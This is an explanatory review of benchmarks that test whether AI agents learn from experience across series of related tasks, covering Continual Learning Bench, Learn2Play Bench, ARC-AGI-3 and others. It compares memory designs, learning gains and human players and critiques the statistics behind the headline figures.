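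Researchers could probably count repeated corrections with existing data. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of sessions, nearly all with GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and links each to the users involved. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked people in chat logs by their scrambled IP addresses to see whether their misconceptions came back. Misconceptions about running code recurred in 7 of 70 cases. The method is imperfect because one person can have several addresses and several people can share one.

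A team can also track repeated mistakes itself. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent for measuring quantum devices and a log of past fixes, each with a note on what a later session should show if the fix worked. After every session, a second agent checks whether each problem stayed fixed, was partly fixed or came back.

The rate at which a mistake recurs should be measured over the sessions where it could have occurred. Suppose a user corrects the date format once and then has 20 more sessions. Five of them involve a date, and the model gets the format wrong in two. The mistake recurred in 10% of all the later sessions, but in 40% of those that involved a date. Counting only repeated complaints could give an even lower figure, because a user who has already explained the format twice may just change the date herself.

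## Tests of improvement over a sequence of related work tasks

Counting how often a corrected mistake returns shows whether one lesson lasted. But a job teaches many lessons, most of them through the work itself. A new analyst finds out which table holds the prices, and a new buyer finds out which supplier always delivers late. Researchers test whether an AI system learns such things by giving it a series of related tasks and checking whether the earlier ones help with the later ones.

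Early tests of this kind used familiar tasks. *StreamBench* (2024) was a first step towards a benchmark for continuous improvement in agents. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gave agents interdependent tasks with databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts). Showing the agents their earlier attempts helped only a little, because much of that material was irrelevant and took up room in the context. These tests also made it hard to distinguish learning from ability. Models have seen many database commands in training, so a stronger model scores higher even if it carries nothing from one task to the next.

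### A benchmark with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues published Continual Learning Bench in June 2026 to separate the two. It measures gain, the difference between a system's scores with and without its history. Gain can only appear if the series contains something to learn, so they admit a task only if it meets three criteria. First, it must have headroom that general knowledge from training can't fill. Second, it must have hidden shared structure, meaning unstated regularities that run through the whole series, such as an opponent's habits. Third, it must offer a way to learn, so that error messages, test results or outcomes in earlier tasks contain information that helps later.

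A series of ordinary programming puzzles can't serve as this kind of test, because solving one reveals nothing about the next. So Asawa and colleagues had to build each series from scratch. Two or three specialists then reviewed whether each series was realistic, whether knowledge from one task would carry over to later ones, and whether improvement would be visible. Each specialist spent about two hours per round of review.

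| Task | Length of the series | What a system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 questions | Cryptic names, units and gaps in the data |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of one frequency band | Which 13 channels exist, including silent ones |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for three furniture shops | Growth rates and the effect of prices |
| Disease studies | 20 studies of an invented disease | Which patient traits predict survival |
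| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two software projects | Where the relevant code and tests are |

Conditions change during each series, though often only from the agent's point of view. In the radio task, the set of channels stays the same, but the narrow channels start transmitting only after 30 scans. An agent that has kept a list of every channel it has seen can add the narrow ones to it. The poker opponents do change their play from one stretch of hands to another, and two of the three come back later, so an agent can benefit from remembering them.

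### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

The database task shows most clearly what a system can gain from experience and how that experience can go out of date. The database holds Amazon reviews and product data for office products, electronics and musical instruments. Asawa and colleagues shortened the column names until they meant little, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two groups. They also added misleading columns, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of the office products. The agent gets no description of any of this.

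For each question the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores

1 − (queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer scores zero. Question 8 asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers that electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, and that a column called vrf marks verified purchases with a 1, needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent without that memory has to find the table and the column first. If it needs three queries, it scores 0.80, so the gain on this question is 0.13. As in the bug-fixing task, the maximum of 1 is hardly reachable, because it requires an answer without any query.

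After question 20 the database changes without notice. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays, so an agent that keeps using it gets a plausible number and no error message. The review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old date entries disappear, so a count based on the old column is too low, again without an error. Always using the new columns doesn't work either, because a new column for verified office purchases is filled in for only 70% of the rows.

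An agent with good notes can answer in one query if the notes are still accurate. A second query to check them would lower its score from 0.93 to 0.87, but an answer based on an outdated note scores zero. If the check always catches an outdated note, checking raises the average score when more than one note in fourteen is outdated, because 14/15 × (1 − 1/14) equals 13/15. An agent that had just noticed one change would have good reason to check its other notes.

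Asawa and colleagues describe a common failure in which a model makes a false assumption about the database early on and keeps using it even after feedback that its answers are wrong. This resembles the conversations in which models kept using their own earlier mistakes, but here the mistake lasts across dozens of tasks.

Experience still helped considerably on balance. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, scoring an average of 0.55 per question, compared with 0.21 for the same system without its history.

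### What the systems gained

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harness on all six tasks. The simplest set-up, labelled plain context in the table, keeps the whole history in the context. The notepad set-up lets the model write and update its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step, while ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after every task. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each ran as one long conversation with automatic summaries. The table shows nine of the twelve combinations. A score of zero is again GPT-5.4's performance without any history.

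| System | Model | Normalized score | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
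| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of its possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built for memory. The evidence for this is clear for ACE, which cost the most and gained little. It is less clear for Mem0, which gained as much as plain context with the same model, although it scored five points lower and the margins of error are wide (±5.9 for Mem0's gain and ±9.1 for plain context's). With Sonnet, plain context gained 7.2 points more than the notepad, slightly more than the sum of the two margins of error (±3.6 and ±3.4).

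These tests also favor plain context, because each series has a few dozen short tasks, or at most 120 poker hands. Months of real work would not fit in a context window. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may run much longer than their series, so the result doesn't show that a company could do without notes.

More capable models did not reliably gain more from experience. Gemini 3 Flash, the small and cheap model, gained 16.4% against 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference well beyond the margins of error. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, although that difference could be chance. Choosing which system to buy also depends on score and cost, which Asawa compares alongside gain in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up. Gemini 3 Flash looks attractive by that comparison, since it gained two thirds as much as the best system at a quarter of the cost.

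The newest of these models came out in April 2026, and later ones may do better.

### Facts carry over better than patterns

Results differ greatly across the six tasks in the average. The next table shows them by task for the best system, plain context with Sonnet 4.6. The normalized gains are calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | Average score without history | Average score with history | Maximum | Normalized gain |
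|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database questions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker (big blinds won per hand) | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Sales forecasting alone supplies almost half of the headline figure. Without it, the average gain would be about 16%.

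In that task, the agent sees last year's sales for one shop and has to forecast sales for 75 combinations of product, shop and year, including shops whose figures it can't see. The company discards its old sales data each year, but the agent may keep its own files. An agent that has saved three years of figures from several shops can estimate how fast sales grow, while an agent with one year from one shop can only guess. Most of the gain probably comes from having more data, which a spreadsheet could store. Keeping a list is also enough in the radio task.

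Poker and the disease studies require the system to infer a pattern from scattered evidence, and the gains there were close to zero. In poker, one opponent calls every bet and never bluffs, so a player who notices should bet heavily with good cards. An agent can have all the earlier hands in its context and still not infer this. The disease studies are also harder to learn from because the agent never sees its scores and can only compare the studies with each other. Specialists judged the pattern learnable, but Asawa and colleagues found no system that learned it.

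This interpretation is based on only six tasks, and poker results are noisy. Without history, GPT-5.4 won between 0.54 and 1.18 big blinds per hand depending on the harness, and each baseline comes from a single run. Small gains or losses at poker are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad won 2.64 big blinds per hand when it played every hand afresh but only 0.96 when it could use its notes, a drop too large to dismiss. With the complete history instead of the notes, the same model improved slightly. Asawa and colleagues say that memory systems can introduce false generalisations and outdated beliefs. A poker note might, for example, describe an opponent who has since left the table. In sales forecasting, the notepad did best of all the systems and raised the same model's average score from 0.36 to 0.84, so a set-up that works very well for one task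 can hurt performance in another.

### Holding on too long and letting go too fast

While some agents hold on to early beliefs too stubbornly, others react too strongly to the latest result. In one sales forecasting task, an agent received a score of 0.945 and concluded that it had predicted too many sales in New York. It then forecast sales of about 230 a year for one king-size bed frame over the next five years. That forecast scored 0.936, and the agent decided that it had predicted too few sales. Its next forecast had sales of the same bed frame rising from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040.

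The score covered all 75 predictions together, so the agent could not tell from it whether the bed frame was the problem. A drop of 0.009 may not have justified any change. An experienced forecaster would weigh one such result against what she already knew about New York, but the agent let the last score override several years of evidence.

Splitting the gain into stability (what survives a change of conditions) and plasticity (how fast a system adapts) gives a similar result. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad showed the most stability, while plain context and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, since nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

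These figures are fragile because few tasks count towards stability. In the database series, a perfect answer to the question right after the migration would add only about three points to a system's normalized gain.

### Five connected assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, contains longer tasks that look more like office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each a series of five assignments, for 89 occupations. In one ladder, the agent works for a chip team that still uses an old version of an open-source processor core. It first compares the old version with the latest one and lists the fixes that affect the team. It then tests whether a faulty counter affects the team's chip, adapts the fix to the old version, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers. The agent needs the list from the first assignment again in the second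 and fourth.

The agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and every level it doesn't reach counts as failed. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 27 items. The systems went through all 120 ladders in a fixed order with frozen weights, keeping their memories and skills from one ladder to the next. Each system did this twice, once with a single submission allowed per level and once with feedback. In the feedback run, a system that failed was told the broad category of the problem and could revise and resubmit.

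Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best of 17 systems. With a single submission, it passed 42.2% of the levels and completed 20.0% of the ladders. With feedback and a revision, it passed 47.7% and completed 23.3% (28 of 120). Sixteen of the 17 systems did better with feedback and a revision. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

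### The same figures without any learning

These results show that the assignments are hard. They don't show whether any system learned from one level to the next, because a system that learned nothing could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose a system passes every level it reaches with a probability of 76%, however many levels it has already done. It completes a ladder with a probability of 0.76⁵, or about 25%. The share of all levels it passes is

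(0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵) / 5 ≈ 47%

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pass rate of 76% | 76.0% | 57.8% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 25.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 85.8% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 47.7% |

The table gives the share of all 120 ladders in which the system passed each level. Of the ladders in which Opus 5 reached a given level, it passed 86% at level 1 and 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% at levels 2 to 5. These rates do not rise steadily with experience.

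Across all 17 systems, the median of these rates rises from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. The exam's developers warn that this doesn't mean later levels are easier, because only the ladders that have gone well so far are still counted. The same effect can look like learning. For example, if a system passes 90% of levels on half of the ladders and 30% on the other half, it passes 60% overall at level 1. The ladders it does badly on soon drop out, and its pass rate on the remaining ones climbs to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89% at levels 2 to 5, although the system has not improved.

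A system could also learn something while its pass rate stays flat, because the average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much harder the later levels are or how much the system's experience offset the added difficulty.

The team describes a comparison that its published results don't include, which is to run the same system again with its harness reset to the initial state before each ladder, and subtract the results. This would measure what a system carries from one ladder to the next, but not what it learns within a ladder. The exam could also be used to measure learning within a ladder, since a run can start at any level with the necessary files from earlier levels prepared in advance. An agent that has worked through levels 1 and 2 could then be compared at level 3 with a copy of itself that has only the files. The comparison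 needs to control for the files because 88 of the 120 ladders refer back to them, and an agent that opens last week's spreadsheet hasn't necessarily learned anything.

Some of the median improvement of 5.3 points may also come from the second attempt itself rather than the feedback. A second submission helps a system that makes random slips even if the feedback is useless, and the exam has no run with a second attempt but no feedback. On the first level, where every system attempts all 120 assignments, Opus 5 passed 95 with one submission and 103 in the run with two. These were separate runs, so they can be compared only roughly, but it seems to have repaired about a third of its 25 failures. The feedback names only a category, so the agent has to find the fault itself, which earlier experiments suggest is the harder part of correcting an error.

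Some of the failures may be grading errors. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash grades the work, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of 732 checklist items, leaving about 23 disagreements across 60 submissions. One wrongly failed item fails a level and ends the ladder, so agreement on whole levels could be noticeably lower. The team reports agreement only for single items.

Six models took the exam in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses for general office work. With feedback, the models passed an average of 28.2% of the levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, and every model did better in Hermes-Agent. The software around a model can thus matter as much as the choice of model, though the harnesses also differ in ways unrelated to memory.

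### Comparisons with an empty memory

Other tests do include runs in which a system starts each task afresh. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that built up skills over a sequence of tasks with agents that started every task from scratch. The agents with experience did better in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, with a total relative gain of 16.9%. This percentage is not comparable with normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For example, a rise from 0.40 to 0.47 is a relative gain of about 17% but a normalized gain of about 12%.

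*SCLATE* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Ten models worked through 346 rounds in ten set-ups of harness and memory, and every set-up with memory beat the same harness without it. Adding a special memory system to a harness that already kept notes was less reliable, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Eight of these involved the Hermes harness, whose own notes and skills were already strong. Together with the results for Mem0 and ACE, this suggests that having some memory helps a lot, but that a more elaborate memory is often no better than a simple one.

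Even in the set-up without memory, one of the ten models often used a tool that let it recover rules from earlier sessions, and it also had the best scores in that set-up. Researchers have to block such routes to get a truly stateless baseline, or they will underestimate the gain from memory.

A comparison with an empty memory can also overstate how much an agent learned from earlier tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes agents that carry out a series of machine-learning research tasks and receive cards with notes from earlier ones. The cards raised a Claude Sonnet model's score by 14.7 points when they matched the task and by 14.9 points when the researchers had shuffled them. If mismatched notes help as much as matching ones, the benefit can't come from the notes' specific lessons. General advice or a reminder of how to approach the work could have the same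 effect.

Shuffled notes are a kind of placebo, and a new drug has to beat a placebo as well as no treatment. In the supplier's letter example, the assistant would be given notes from another company. If it still writes better letters with them, the notes help, but not because they contain this company's way of writing dates. Continual Learning Bench has no such control. It needs one less than most benchmarks do, because a note about how one database stores its prices is of no use for another. In the sales task, though, a good forecasting script might help with any company's data.

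The choice of tasks also matters, because if the tasks in a series have little in common, a good memory system performs no better than a poor one. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore controlled how tasks relate to each other in series covering coding, research and reasoning. In some of these series, later tasks combine what earlier ones required. Series of this kind showed the differences between memory designs more clearly than series that had not been deliberately arranged. When a benchmark finds that several memory systems perform equally well, the reason may only be that its tasks had too little in common for memory to help.

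### A trainee's second day

The tests described so far involve dozens or hundreds of tasks. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers only two consecutive working days. Its agent plays an intern who has to check transactions, attend meetings on time, plan advertising campaigns and ask simulated colleagues for missing information. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent reaches.

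The learning experiment uses 50 scenarios with two to six tasks each. After day 1, the agent gets automated feedback on which checkpoints it missed. It thinks this over and writes down lessons, which are available to it on day 2. The day 2 tasks are of the same types and in the same order, but with different names, files and numbers.

| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
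| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Both agents did worse on the second day. Fu and colleagues found that the lessons often concerned the wrong thing. An agent that missed one checkpoint on day 1 would write a lesson about it and then miss a different one on day 2, as if it had learned to put the day first in dates and then got the currency wrong. On easy tasks the agent had made few mistakes, so it had few lessons, and these could mislead it. On hard tasks it had more lessons and improved slightly.

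A drop from one day to the next is weaker evidence than a negative gain, because the day 2 tasks might have been harder. Both models, GPT-4o from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, are also old by now. The researchers chose them because their results were middling.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues wrote their own hints about how to approach each task in a selection of hard tasks, at several levels of detail. GPT-4o scored 0.24 without the hints and as much as 0.83 with them. The lessons the agent had written for itself had added only 0.04 on hard tasks.

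The difference is partly because the hints were made for the tasks in which the agent used them, while its own lessons came from the day before and had to fit new details. But the model could use good advice when it had it, so at least on these tasks the larger problem was working out that advice from its own mistakes.

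## Learning hidden rules by trial and error, compared with people

Models' training text covers meetings and advertising campaigns, as well as the databases and software used in most other tests. An agent that handles these better on its second day may therefore not have learned anything new, so some researchers test learning with invented rules.

*Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) used a board game in which the player has to try moves to discover the researcher's rule for which pieces may go into which buckets.

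Invented rules don't stay new to AI models for long, however. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes puzzles made of coloured grids, each with its own hidden rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on one of them, called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the foundation's puzzles do. The prompt had given the grid as numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model had apparently seen many of these puzzles in training. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train it on the solutions, so keeping the test puzzles secret no longer guarantees that they are new to the model.

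### Twenty games without instructions

Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, consists of 20 new text games. The player reads a description of the situation, picks one of the listed actions and reads what happened. Each complete playthrough, called an episode, ends with a score, which Li and colleagues rescale so that 100 equals a reference score for that game. The reference score is the proven maximum in 14 games and an estimate or a partly proven value in the other six.

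Agents play 15 of the games for five episodes each and the five hardest for ten episodes each. The hard games count three times as much, so each group makes up half of the total. Every agent plays the whole series of episodes three times, starting from scratch each time.

Some rules deliberately contradict common sense. For example, an office game called SynergyCorp rewards stealing a colleague's lunch. A model that relies on what it has read about offices will do badly until it starts to learn from the results of its actions.

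Ten of the games are fixed, with the same map, recipes or sequence of events in every episode. In the other ten, the characters, menus or layouts change between episodes but the rule stays the same. An agent can improve at the fixed games by repeating what worked last time, but to improve at the others it also has to know why it worked.

### The king's dinners

Poisoner is one of the reshuffled games. The player is trying to poison the king and has to serve him a dish he will accept at each of three banquets. Each banquet has a new menu of eight dishes, and the player can serve only one. The player scores 33 for one accepted dish, 67 for two and 100 for three.

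The dishes differ in eight features. In the version that Li and colleagues scored, the king accepts a dish only if it is spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. He doesn't care whether it is sour, salty or hot. The player doesn't know these preferences. For each feature, the king might insist on it, refuse it or not care, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations of preferences.

**Episode 1.** Suppose the king rejects two dishes and accepts a third that is spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft, unsweetened, sour, salty and hot. A rejection rules out only the tastes that the dish would have satisfied, which are 2⁸ = 256 of the 6,561. An acceptance rules out every taste that the dish would not have satisfied, leaving at most 256. The player scores 33 but has ruled out most of the possible tastes.

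**Episode 2.** Serving the dish that most resembles the accepted one can fail. Each menu contains at least one dish that fits the king's taste and at least one that misses by a single feature. For example, the king will reject a mild dish that matches the accepted one in its other seven features. He will accept a bland, cold dish that isn't sour if it meets all his requirements, even though it matches in only five. The player therefore needs to find out which features don't matter. If the king accepts a dish that isn't sour, sourness doesn't matter, and at most 128 possible tastes remain.

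**Episode 3.** The king accepts a cold dish, which rules out temperature and leaves 64 possible tastes. A test of saltiness leaves 32. From then on, the player can score 100 on any menu by choosing a dish with the five remaining features. Some of these might not matter either, but a dish with all five satisfies every taste that is still possible.

One run with Kimi K3 went much like this. The agent compared accepted dishes from the first two episodes and saw that sourness was irrelevant, then ruled out temperature in the third and went on to test saltiness. In a run with GPT-5 Mini, by contrast, the agent served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in episodes 2, 3 and 5. In its notes, the agent recommended always choosing the same position, although the king had accepted some dishes from that position and rejected others.

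Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100 in all three trials. Claude Opus 5 never got past 33 when it started every episode without a record of the previous ones.

### Six ways of keeping experience

Li and colleagues compared six methods that differ in what the agent keeps between episodes. The table shows the results for two models over all 20 games. The peak is the best episode of each trial, averaged over trials. As before, the learning gain compares the last few episodes with the first few.

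| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3: peak | Average | Learning gain | Opus 5: peak | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete record of earlier episodes | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Rewritten instructions and a helper program (EvoTest) | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
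| Collection of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Workflows from successful episodes (Agent Workflow Memory) | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

Agents with no memory of earlier episodes didn't improve, but their peak scores were still above 50. A strong model can thus score well on an unfamiliar game without learning from one episode to the next. With Opus 5, Agent Workflow Memory, which ignores failed episodes, did hardly better than no memory, and in Poisoner the results were identical.

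Li and colleagues emphasise that complete records can beat more elaborate methods, and with Kimi K3 complete records matched or beat the other methods on every measure. Compared with EvoTest, though, only their learning gain was clearly higher. The average scores were equal, and the lead in peak score was only 0.9 points, while results varied by about 4 points from trial to trial. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the best peak and average scores and ReasoningBank had the largest learning gain. Averaged over these two models and GPT-5 Mini, complete records had the highest average score and learning gain, and Reflexion had the highest peak score.

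Distilling experience into lessons seems to have brought no reliable advantage, much as memory systems brought none over plain context in Continual Learning Bench. But keeping complete records with Opus 5 cost an estimated $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion, because the agent rereads the whole history before every action.

### One failure becomes a rule

An agent with a complete record can go back to the evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. In GemForge, the player makes gems from raw materials and fuses pairs of gems into more valuable ones. A wrong pair uses up both gems and produces slag. In one run with Opus 5 and EvoTest, the agent had tried a single fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth episode, its instructions ruled out all second- and third-tier fusions, including one that would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points out of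 a possible 791.

A single failure is weak evidence in this game, which has four recipes for second-tier gems. If there are five different first-tier gems, they can form ten pairs, so a random first attempt fails at least 60% of the time. The attempt showed only that jade and opal made slag, but the lesson drawn from it covers every pair the agent had not tried.

Li and colleagues caution that this case doesn't prove that distillation caused the difference in overall scores. Other GemForge results support them. With Kimi K3, EvoTest had an average peak score of 81.8 in this game, while complete records had only 28.6. Complete records also did poorly with Opus 5, at 17.4. These figures vary by 25 to 38 points between trials, so the choice of method explains at most part of what happened.

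Agents can also draw hasty conclusions even when they use no special memory method. Li and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness that lets the model decide when to review earlier results, take notes or run a calculation. In one GemForge run, Opus 5 saw a fusion fail and noted "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

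Repeating such a plan is sometimes sensible, because a test lowers the current score and can raise only later ones. Suppose a test loses 100 points and has a one-in-four chance of revealing a plan that scores 600 instead of 426. In episode 2 of five, three episodes remain to use the better plan, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 3 × 174, or about 131 points. In episode 4, with one episode left, it is only about 44. The run with EvoTest stopped testing when it could still have gained many points.

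An agent can know the rules and still fail. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. One Opus 5 agent had recorded the relevant taboos but gave each guest the first safe room, so no safe room was left for the last guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored higher in OpenCode than with any of the six methods, perhaps because they could investigate a surprise before continuing. GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode, peaking at 34.0, compared with 47.0 to 53.5 with the six methods, so being free to investigate seems to help only a model that does it well. A harness made for the model can help more. Opus 5 peaked at 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 74.5 in OpenCode.

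### When the surface changes

Most agents improved more slowly when the layout changed between episodes, but some slowed much more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the layout stayed the same and 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5 slowed much less, from 4.10 to 3.51.

In SynergyCorp, each boss has a desk with visible traits, some of which indicate what that boss rewards. By the tenth episode of one trial, the stronger model, Opus 5, had learned from earlier episodes how to use these traits and often chose an effective action immediately. It scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 started from the same situation, used some of its 30 actions to find out what each new boss liked, and scored 67.

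### Students against agents

Li and colleagues also recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game. The students got paid for taking part, with extra rewards for the highest scores. They could not use code or AI tools.

| Player | Peak | Average | Learning gain | Slope per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 | +4.62 |
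| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |

The best student has the highest peak and the steepest slope, but a lower average than the three strongest agents. Those agents also have larger learning gains, so the two measures of learning, slope and learning gain, give different rankings.

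The first row combines the best performances of many students, because Li and colleagues picked the student with the highest peak for each game. In Roommates, where players assign tenants to rooms and can score below zero, the selected student reached 100 in the third episode but averaged −4.7. The agents' peaks are averages across trials, so an agent whose three trials peak at 40, 60 and 80 gets 60. If three students had those peaks, the first row would use only the 80.

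The best of about 25 people can score high by luck alone. If 25 equally able students played a game and their peak scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 20, the highest peak would be about 83 on average. The real students surely differed in ability, but we can't separate ability from luck using the top score alone.

The comparison with all students gives the opposite result. In OpenCode, ten of the eleven models had a higher peak and a larger learning gain than the average student. But some students may not have tried very hard. In Model Auditor, where the player predicts the output of a hidden machine, one of the two highest-scoring students ran 40 tests in the first episode, then 17, 17, 1 and 0 in the next four. Opus 5 wrote a program for the same game and scored 100 in two episodes. Students who could not use code had to do more of this work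 by hand.

Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more. In fixed games, the action sequences of consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for Opus 5 agents. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents in 52 of 238 (22%). The difference in record rates could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the students, because people selected for a high peak score are more likely to have set new records. Some of the agents kept nothing between episodes, so they could not have changed their strategy deliberately.

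The human study shows that people can work out these rules within a few episodes, and that the best of them sometimes found what most agents missed. In GemForge, the best student reached 99.9, compared with 50.1 for Opus 5.5. But strong agents improved more than a typical student in these games, so the study doesn't show that people generally learn faster than agents. A fairer comparison would be between the best of 25 students and the best of 25 agent runs. Even that would cover only five or ten rounds of a game, which is very different from a first year in a job.

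### Learning inside a single game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests a different part of the same ability with puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a few controls but no instructions, and has to discover both the goal and the rules. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

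The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human reference player takes h actions on a level and the agent takes a, the agent's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Harder levels count more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed it. This ensures that every game is solvable, but not that most people solve it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

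When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and OpenAI investigated why it wasn't higher. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

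By September, GPT-6 Astra had two very different scores on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, that compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

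Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Keeping the record of earlier steps helped more than thinking longer at each step. The gap between the harnesses shows how much an agent's ability to learn can depend on software that users never see. The gap doesn't measure the effect of memory alone, because the Standard harness also keeps some notes and the two manage long histories differently.

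On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. This is strong evidence that models don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new. ARC Prize adds that these games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

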